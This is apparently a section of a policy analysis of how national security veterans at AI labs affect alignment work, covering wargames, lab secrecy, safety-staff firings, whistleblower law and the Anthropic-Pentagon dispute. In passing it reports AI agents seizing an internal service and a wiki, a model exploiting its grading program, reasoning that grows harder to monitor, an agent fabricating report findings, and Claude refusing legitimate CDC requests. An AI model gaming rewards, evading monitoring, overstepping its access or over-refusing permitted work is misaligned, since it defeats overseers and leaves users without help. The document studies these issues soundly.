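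Players remained wary of other states and asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the crisis while America was busy. In every run, some of them also wanted a plan to keep AI research going through a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. These players did not see stopping AI research as the answer, even with rogue agents in the power grid.

Their requests included work that only alignment researchers could do. They wanted to learn the rogue agent's goals, find out how to communicate with it, and capture copies of it for study. Many pointed out that the people who could do this work are mostly at private companies. An official in that position would want the labs to have spent more on alignment beforehand.

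In the second half of the exercise, someone told the players the cause, an advantage a real lab would not have. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in July 2026, the staff responsible did not understand what they were seeing. In RAND's scenario, a team that had blamed China in the first half might have spent the week moving ships. A lab could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by searching for a foreign intruder while its own agent kept acting.

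The exercises may be a poor guide to the labs for other reasons too. The players acted for a government, which loses little if one company delays a product. They had no investors or competing lab to worry about, and no time to prepare. RAND invited people who dealt with AI policy or had shown an interest in it. The officials came from the Treasury, Commerce and State Departments as well as the military and the intelligence agencies, so some would not count as national security veterans.

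RAND has since brought in players from business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, but these dealt with lost jobs and economic disruption. A more useful game for this question would have players act as a lab's leaders. They would learn that their new model had failed an alignment test and that a Chinese lab was about to release something similar. Half the groups would include a retired general or intelligence officer. If those groups released the model more often than the others, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim.

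### Security thinkers who would accept delay

Many people in the security world have warned about misalignment without being prompted by a game. Jim Mitre, a RAND researcher who had worked on strategy at the Pentagon, told lawmakers in March 2025 that AGI might act against its designers' intentions and, in the extreme, resist being turned off (The Washington Times, 2025). A paper he and his colleague Joel Predd had published the month before listed AI systems acting on their own among five hard problems that AGI poses for national security, along with new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs building weapons of mass destruction, and general instability.

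Other RAND analysts have questioned whether winning should be the aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They said this was not a plan for winning the race, but they did not propose restricting the pace of progress either. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) still described AI as a competition but treated resilience and risk management as central to competing well.

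Richard Fontaine's own think tank, the Center for a New American Security, has also published a report on misalignment, *Off Target* (March 2026), which treats it as a defence problem. A commander who sends an AI agent to map enemy radar needs it to do exactly that, and an agent that invents radar sites to complete its report is worse than no agent. Fontaine may not agree with the report, but as head of the organisation he very likely knows about the problem.

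Some former officials have gone much further. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Most of the AI industry would regard such a halt as a defeat. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had both spent years on policy towards China.

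Their signatures show that people with long security careers can support slowing down, but they are weaker evidence about the veterans whom labs employ. A company that intends to build superintelligence is unlikely to recruit someone who has called for a ban on it, so the veterans it hires may be more comfortable with fast AI development than their former colleagues are.

The government has also accepted some delay. Kahl said on the podcast that the Trump administration had acted to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and, he thought, had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. At Aspen, Chhabra had praised the same administration's pursuit of dominance. But holding back a release is much easier to reconcile with a race than pausing development, because the lab still has the model, the government can still use it, and China's labs have fewer chances to distil it. An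 alignment problem may require the lab to stop training the model or stop using it internally, and so lose part of its lead.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubt that talk of national security makes AI safer. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argued that AI companies and AI safety groups have used a supposed arms race and speculative dangers to humanity to justify taking greater risks. Nuclear and defence systems have had to meet agreed limits on risk since the Cold War. In their view, the industry has replaced those established methods with vague ones of its own so that the armed forces can adopt its models faster, which makes the United States less secure.

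Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is serious, and it fits the claim that racing lowers standards. A builder of reactor controls has to estimate how often they will fail and show that the rate is acceptable, and no lab can do the same for a language model that helps choose targets. But their argument is awkward for anyone who wants to protect alignment work from security veterans, because they blame technologists for the lower standards and count much of the talk about existential risk as part of the problem. Their remedy is the strict assurance that defence engineers already practise. A veteran who had certified nuclear systems might be well placed to insist on it, but labs have mostly hired people from policy, intelligence and command.

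### How the view could reach a lab's decisions

Baker and Chhabra have outward-facing jobs. When they described their work in the Freeman Spogli Institute transcript, neither mentioned choosing research projects or deciding when a model is ready.

Mulligan described influence in the other direction. She said at Aspen that she had been perhaps the first person at OpenAI, apart from one colleague, with any national security background. People in such companies did not naturally think about the security implications, she said, and she and others had spent a lot of time improving their understanding. She also said that people like her and Chhabra told their companies when they needed to talk to the national security community about a new capability.

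Most of the effects Mulligan described were on government work. OpenAI had built demonstrations of how its models could help develop drones and analyze satellite images. She hoped the next step would be models trained on government data for noncommercial purposes. Such projects need engineers and computing power, so they could crowd out alignment work even if everyone at the company thought alignment was vital. They could equally take people from product work. Mulligan did not say where the engineers would come from.

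The fourth premise is the weakest for the decisions that matter most to alignment. Nobody has produced a memo or a witness showing that a veteran argued against an alignment measure because it would help China. Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause development in February 2026, but its chief executive had already been writing about China for more than a year and didn't need an adviser to raise the subject.

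A focus on China could also displace alignment work more slowly, through government requirements. Labs tell officials how far ahead of China they are and which dangers to worry about, officials write requirements, and the labs have to meet them. Chhabra said the government now wants to test models before release, test the safeguards on models that anyone can use, and have a say in who gets access to the most dangerous ones. It had asked the labs for a lot of advice on how this should work. If the advice covers hacking and weapons but leaves out misalignment, every lab will have a legal or political reason to put its evaluators on hacking and weapons first.

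Baker and Chhabra are among the people giving that advice. Baker wanted the government to have about ten times as many experts who can evaluate frontier models. Chhabra thought alignment and safety researchers from the labs would volunteer for such posts, even at government pay, if officials listened to them. That would help the tests, but the labs would lose those researchers for as long as they served in government.

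## Secrecy rules and open disagreement about safety

Alignment researchers need information as well as computing power. They have to see how models behave in training and tests, compare models, and tell someone who can act when a result looks wrong. Under the need-to-know rule at security agencies, people see a secret only if their own task requires it, and an employee who takes an interest in other teams' projects is a possible insider risk. Veterans who bring these habits to a lab could crowd out alignment work even if the lab's budget still funded the same researchers and computing power.

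### How one access rule stops a thief and a researcher

Suppose all 300 researchers at a lab can read the training logs of its next model. A foreign intelligence service that recruits any one of them gets the logs. If a new security chief limits access to the 20 people who train the model, a recruit picked at random has only a 1 in 15 chance of having access, so the rule works well against theft.

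In the logs, the model's scores also jump whenever engineers change the program that marks its answers. Six of the 300 researchers once worked on a model that had learned to exploit its marking program, and any of them would recognise this pattern, which most people would take for noise. If the lab chose the 20 people who can see the logs without regard to that experience, there is about a 66% chance that it left out all six and that nobody with access understands the pattern.

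Adding one of the six would solve the problem and barely weaken security, since 21 people would have access instead of 20. But the lab doesn't know whom to add, because nobody has noticed the fault yet. If all six belong to a separate alignment team of 30, the lab could admit the whole team. Then 50 people would have access, and a random recruit would have a one-in-six chance of having the logs. That would weaken security significantly, but much less than opening the logs to everyone.

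Need-to-know works best when someone can say in advance who needs a piece of information. That is easy enough when repairing a radar, but much harder with a fault in a model, because the fault may surprise everyone, including the person who drew up the access list.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The wartime project that built the first atomic bombs had a similar problem. Its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs, but the army did not tell the workers what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman described the result in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers moving uranium solution without special care. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way.

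Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb took and believed the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a chain reaction start with far less uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had physicists calculate the safe amounts and sent Feynman to explain them. Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety unless people at the plant understood how the material behaved. A colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed, and the engineers changed their designs.

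Feynman told this story some thirty years later and enjoyed telling stories, so he may have tidied the details. Critics of security culture can point out that secrecy hid a deadly hazard from the people closest to it until a visitor noticed. Defenders can point out that the colonel gave up an important rule within minutes once a physicist had explained the danger, which Feynman admired. A lab faces a harder problem than the colonel did, because the physicists already understood neutrons and only had to share what they knew, while nobody yet fully understands why models misbehave.

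### Tents and the monitoring of staff

OpenAI has a need-to-know policy called information tenting, under which employees may work only on projects for which they have specific clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, only people with access could discuss it with the team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vetted staff more closely, and that it sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. At one stage, the rules were so strict that they slowed work involving several teams.

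This slowdown is evidence that secrecy hindered work at a real lab, but it affected staff in general, and nobody has reported how much it slowed alignment researchers. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, three months after Nakasone joined the board, so the timing is consistent with a veteran's influence, but also with the company wanting to surprise its competitors.

By November 2026 Anthropic was also monitoring its staff for insider risk, partly with recruits from US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI had put up the "tented spaces" in its offices that Constantin described. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it protected its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Veterans are more clearly involved in monitoring staff than in most of the labs' other security measures, because some were hired to do it.

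Insider-risk monitoring usually flags unusual behaviour, such as opening files from someone else's project, copying a lot of data or writing often to outsiders. An alignment researcher might do all of this in an ordinary week while comparing how three models cheat and asking an outside evaluator to check the findings. An investigator who understands the job can clear this up with a phone call. The greater harm could come if researchers stop opening the files because they expect the call. How often that happens is unknown and would be hard to measure, even from inside a lab.

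### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

Confidentiality rules can also silence someone who wants more security. In spring 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards published his essays about the race with China.

Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing its weights or key methods. The colleagues and leaders who read it mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed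 the company's leaders about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning. By his account, reported in Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, human resources called his warning about the Chinese Communist Party "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, after he shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this secret, because OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment within four years. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because of the memo. He said a lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal.

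OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. It later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the story looked bad for OpenAI if true and complete, but warned readers that they had heard only one side.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI's managers punished him for asking for the stronger security that national security veterans are supposed to bring. A former head of the NSA might well have been receptive to his memo, but OpenAI didn't appoint one to its board until that June, after Aschenbrenner had left.

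### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published an open letter. OpenAI replied that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

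The three give different accounts of what happened. The table draws on their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and on social media posts quoted by ABC News and by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason, as the researcher gives it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI said, but would not put in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
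| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the work on safety cases | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | He believes they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and board members and senior executives knew of the work |

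Contact with METR can't explain all three dismissals, because Wang's account doesn't involve METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but it gave no details and did not connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A thief would want that information too, so the company may have had a serious reason to protect it. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, nobody outside the company can tell whether the three broke a clear rule.

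The dismissals could harm alignment work even if OpenAI was within its rights. Korbak and others wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be enough to get someone suddenly fired, and that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. People who have just lost their jobs may exaggerate such fears, and no survey has checked whether the remaining staff share them. But researchers who aren't sure whether they're allowed to email METR have an obvious reason not to.

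OpenAI also lost people who were working on an urgent alignment problem. Korbak was investigating why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep the problem from getting worse. The two sides dispute whether a security rule was the real reason Korbak and Balesni had to leave.

Balesni's work also shows why the labs can't just keep a model's design secret and share everything about its behaviour. How well people can monitor a model depends partly on its architecture. To agree on limits for architectures that nobody can monitor, companies have to tell one another something about their designs, which are among their most valuable secrets. In September, *The Information* published an article about a supposedly less monitorable design behind Astra. Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking it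 and said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree.

### Whether a veteran had a part in the decisions

None of these accounts mentions a security veteran taking part in either decision. Aschenbrenner spoke of OpenAI's leadership, its human resources department and a lawyer, and he was fired before Nakasone or Mahairas joined. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Mahairas runs corporate security, which might be expected to help investigate mishandled information, but nobody has said that he did so here or that he recommended the firings.

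Nakasone's only part in this was as a recipient of the letter. The three addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, on which he sits, and to two other oversight bodies. They asked the committee to protect outside access and open debate, so they evidently thought it might still do so.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details before giving material to outsiders, and both believed this was normal at OpenAI. The company was already strict about confidentiality in 2024, before its best-known security hires arrived, so it is difficult to blame them for the same strictness in 2026. The hires may still have made breaches easier to detect.

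### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report safety concerns. A developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting it if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors and officers at least every quarter.

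SB 53's whistleblower protections cover less than an alignment researcher might want. An engineer who happens to find a fault may not qualify for them, because managing safety risks is not part of the job. A gradual loss of monitorability might be alarming without yet being a specific and substantial danger. The law also does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

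Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He has a good argument, since such a law might let any employee hand a model's design to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But he said the lack of legal protection did not make the October firings right, and he withheld judgment until more facts came out.

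If SB 53 had existed in 2024, Aschenbrenner could have argued that it protected his memo to the board, but it would not have protected the document he gave to outside researchers. Earlier whistleblower law mostly protected people who reported lawbreaking, and a lab can have weak security without breaking any law. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protections, saying that many of them feared retaliation.

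Whistleblower law also helps only people who have seen something worth reporting. In the example of the training logs, the six researchers who would have recognised the fault have nothing to report, because the access rule kept them from seeing the logs.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators can fill part of that gap if a lab lets them look across its projects. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, which critics thought was too little time, with too little access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic said the same month that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. Korbak, Wang and Balesni fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to narrow METR's access or end the work.

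An evaluator who can enter only with the company's permission is in a weak position. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the danger of self-policing. That view is unsurprising from someone who helps AI whistleblowers, but an earlier incident supports it. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months but did not disclose it before independent researchers did. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

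Security veterans could help here because governments have long had to let selected outsiders inspect secrets. An employee of a US intelligence agency can take a complaint about classified work to an inspector general or, through a set procedure, to the intelligence committees in Congress. A lab could do something similar by vetting a few METR staff, giving them standing access to training logs, and naming someone who can tell a researcher the same day whether a document may be shared outside the lab. That would also meet one of the letter's requests, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

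People may not trust such a channel. Snowden says he raised his concerns inside the NSA before leaking its documents, but the agency disputes his account.

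## Limits on military use: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over two use restrictions, which are contract or policy terms that forbid certain uses of a model, and signed an agreement with OpenAI. Both companies employed security veterans, so the dispute is a public test of how such labs behave when the military wants something from them. It tests alignment only indirectly, because alignment concerns the model's own behavior rather than what people do with it.

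An intelligence officer might ask a model to work out where everyone at a protest lives from phone records the government has bought. A model that does what its user wants will do this well, so only a rule against such uses protects the protesters. Another officer might ask a model to watch a road and report army trucks, and the model might report school buses as trucks because its training rewarded it for finding trucks. This use is permitted, and the fault lies in what the model learned.

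Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and has customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, with a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

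Use restrictions and alignment work address the same problem when a model is too unreliable for a job. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. Suppose a model picks the wrong target in 2% of cases. In 1,000 strikes, it would hit 20 wrong targets. If an officer had to approve each strike and caught nine in ten errors, it would hit two. Requiring approval would prevent most of the harm without improving the model, whether the errors came from misalignment or incompetence.

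Better models would weaken this argument, and Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic defended the surveillance limit, by contrast, mainly as a matter of fundamental rights. A more accurate and obedient model would make that limit more important, because it would be better at spying. Anthropic also had one reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

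### From a contract term to a blacklist

The Pentagon's terms had always included these limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

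At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other by treating the company as a danger and Claude as essential. He had also offered to work with the Pentagon on making models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Such a project might have brought government money into research close to alignment.

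On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, a month earlier than Fortune's account suggests. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

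Michael had argued for the designation in a four-page memo two days earlier. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he objected to the company's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

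The ban also affected safety work. The NNSA, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear weapons classifier, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear whether these covered the classifier.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the company's account of the terms, including an amendment of 2 March.

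| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, within the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with bought data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
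| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, filters that OpenAI runs, use only through the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI said this gave it more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It has a good argument on enforcement, because a company that runs its own filters can notice and block a forbidden use, while Anthropic would have had to learn of one from a leak or from the Pentagon.

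OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's because its limit on weapons applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI says later rule changes would not loosen the agreement because it refers to the rules as they stand today. In the published text, however, only the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is clearly fixed to a date. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement does not permit. But a drone with a radio link could take its targets from a model in a data centre, and the filters and staff would then have to catch that use.

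The surveillance term covers only intentional spying, so it would not clearly apply if a model gathered more information about Americans than anyone had asked for. Anthropic had worried about this kind of unreliability, and a contract can do little to prevent it. Preventing it would require alignment work to make models stay within their instructions.

State Department official Jeremy Lewin said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If he is right, the companies differed more in what they would accept than in what the Pentagon offered them. OpenAI's account also makes it less likely that Michael's fear of interference was the main reason for the blacklisting, because OpenAI says it kept the right to run and update filters on a model in military use, which is more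 control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin gave the company a preliminary victory on 26 March and ruled for it on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue there covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. By the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into it. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it.

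The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law before that court is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that a supplier can do this with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for Claude. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

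Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant to address deliberate subversion and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under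 the 2018 law, even though Lin struck down the other designation.

The appeals ruling could affect alignment work more than the contract dispute did. The majority treated a supplier's power to retrain its model as part of the risk, and retraining is the usual way to fix a misaligned model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Labs that want military customers now have a reason to train their models to refuse less, even though the judges did not hold that safety training is itself a security risk and the case involved a company that had refused a specific term.

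It may also have a reason to say less about their faults. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were together enough to justify the label. Every frontier model is unpredictable, and alignment researchers publish much of the evidence for this. A supplier that publishes such evidence could be helping the government build a case against it.

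The concern about over-constrained models has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. It would also be a failure of alignment, since the model would block work that both its developer and its user wanted done.

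### What the veterans did

OpenAI's veterans mostly explained and defended the company's decision. Current and former employees had criticised the agreement in public, and customers were deleting the ChatGPT app in unusual numbers. The Information reported that Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak, a researcher who has focused on AI safety, joined the chief executive, Sam Altman, in trying to calm the staff. Because Barak took part, it is hard to describe the dispute as one between security people and safety people.

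OpenAI published the stricter surveillance term that same Monday, 2 March. The timing suggests that criticism from staff and customers influenced the change more than any veteran did, although Mulligan, who negotiates such agreements, may have helped secure it. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The fear that Paul Nakasone's seat on the board would give the NSA, his old agency, access to OpenAI's systems has not come true, at least for this contract.

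In April, OpenAI's Sasha Baker told a conference that a generation of analysts, soldiers and diplomats would have to learn to keep applying what the Pentagon calls "appropriate human judgment". She said that AI might revolutionise the targeting cycle, in which armed forces choose and attack targets, and that mistakes in defence could have much greater consequences (Nextgov). The phrase does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or at what stage. Training people to check a model's answers is sensible, but it works best for errors they can recognise. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target, for example, may not notice that the model has left out evidence against attacking it.

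The best-known resignation came from outside both the security and the alignment staff. Caitlin Kalinowski had led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work for 16 months when she announced her resignation on 7 March. She thought AI had an important role in national security, but she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). Landymore quoted her complaint that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined". Kalinowski objected to how people might use the models and how fast the company had decided, so her departure is weak evidence about whether alignment work lost anything.

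The influence of Anthropic's veterans is harder to trace. In describing the February meeting, Lin named only two of the company's representatives, Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy. Tarun Chhabra, Richard Fontaine and the members of the advisory council may have privately advised Amodei either to hold firm or to compromise.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, a group of former senior national security officials, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. The docket entries do not name the members of the groups, so some of Anthropic's own advisers could be among them.

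The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. When Lin ruled against the government, Thayer said that a company could decline the Pentagon's business but could not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). His argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Amodei. But Anthropic could not veto anything once Claude was in use, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

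The briefs are good evidence that people with long security careers can oppose the Pentagon. They are weaker evidence of support for Anthropic's limits, because someone can want the military to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose and still think the label is unlawful. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not get the label, but signed its own agreement.

### How much the comparison shows

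Anthropic and OpenAI both had many security veterans but answered the Pentagon differently, which suggests that a security background does not simply make people side with it. But OpenAI had hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic and had a retired general on its board, and two companies are too few to rule out that this explains the difference. Anthropic's earlier commitments probably explain its refusal better than its number of veterans does. Its two limits were in its Pentagon terms before Fontaine and the council arrived, and the company regarded them as part of the purpose for which it was founded.

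The veterans could still have influenced how much Anthropic conceded. The company gave up most of its other restrictions during talks that began after Fontaine and the council had arrived. By January its terms permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It might have conceded as much without the veterans, since Hegseth was making the same demand of every AI supplier.

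A better objection to the test is that both companies wanted to supply the military and differed only on terms. In early March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Even after the blacklisting, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences" (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei, 2026). If the main effect of veterans is to draw a lab into military work, comparing two labs that already do that work would miss it.

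The objection is largely right, although "only on terms" understates the difference. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and few companies would accept that loss over a minor difference in terms. The dates suggest that veterans did not draw Anthropic into military work. It says it has supported the US military since June 2024, a year before Fontaine became a trustee, and Chhabra was still working in the White House then. OpenAI made its classified agreement two years after Mulligan joined. That timing fits gradual influence from inside, but it also fits OpenAI taking the opening left by Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says it waited until its safeguards were ready.

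Neither company's choice shows what happened to alignment work. Three months of emails with Michael, and then the lawsuits, must have taken some of Amodei's attention. OpenAI promised that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances would stay involved in the Pentagon's use of its models. If six researchers each gave half their time to this, other alignment projects would lose the equivalent of three full-time researchers. Those six might also see failures that no laboratory test produces, though secrecy could keep them from telling their colleagues. OpenAI has not said how many researchers take part or which team they come from.

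The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies also provided for "risk forecasting" about the companies' own future models, according to the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. The work could give alignment researchers an audience among officials. But a company that tells the Pentagon its next model may be hard to control is warning a customer about its own product, and since the September ruling it also has to consider whether the Pentagon will use the warning against it.

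## Alignment decisions before and after the appointments

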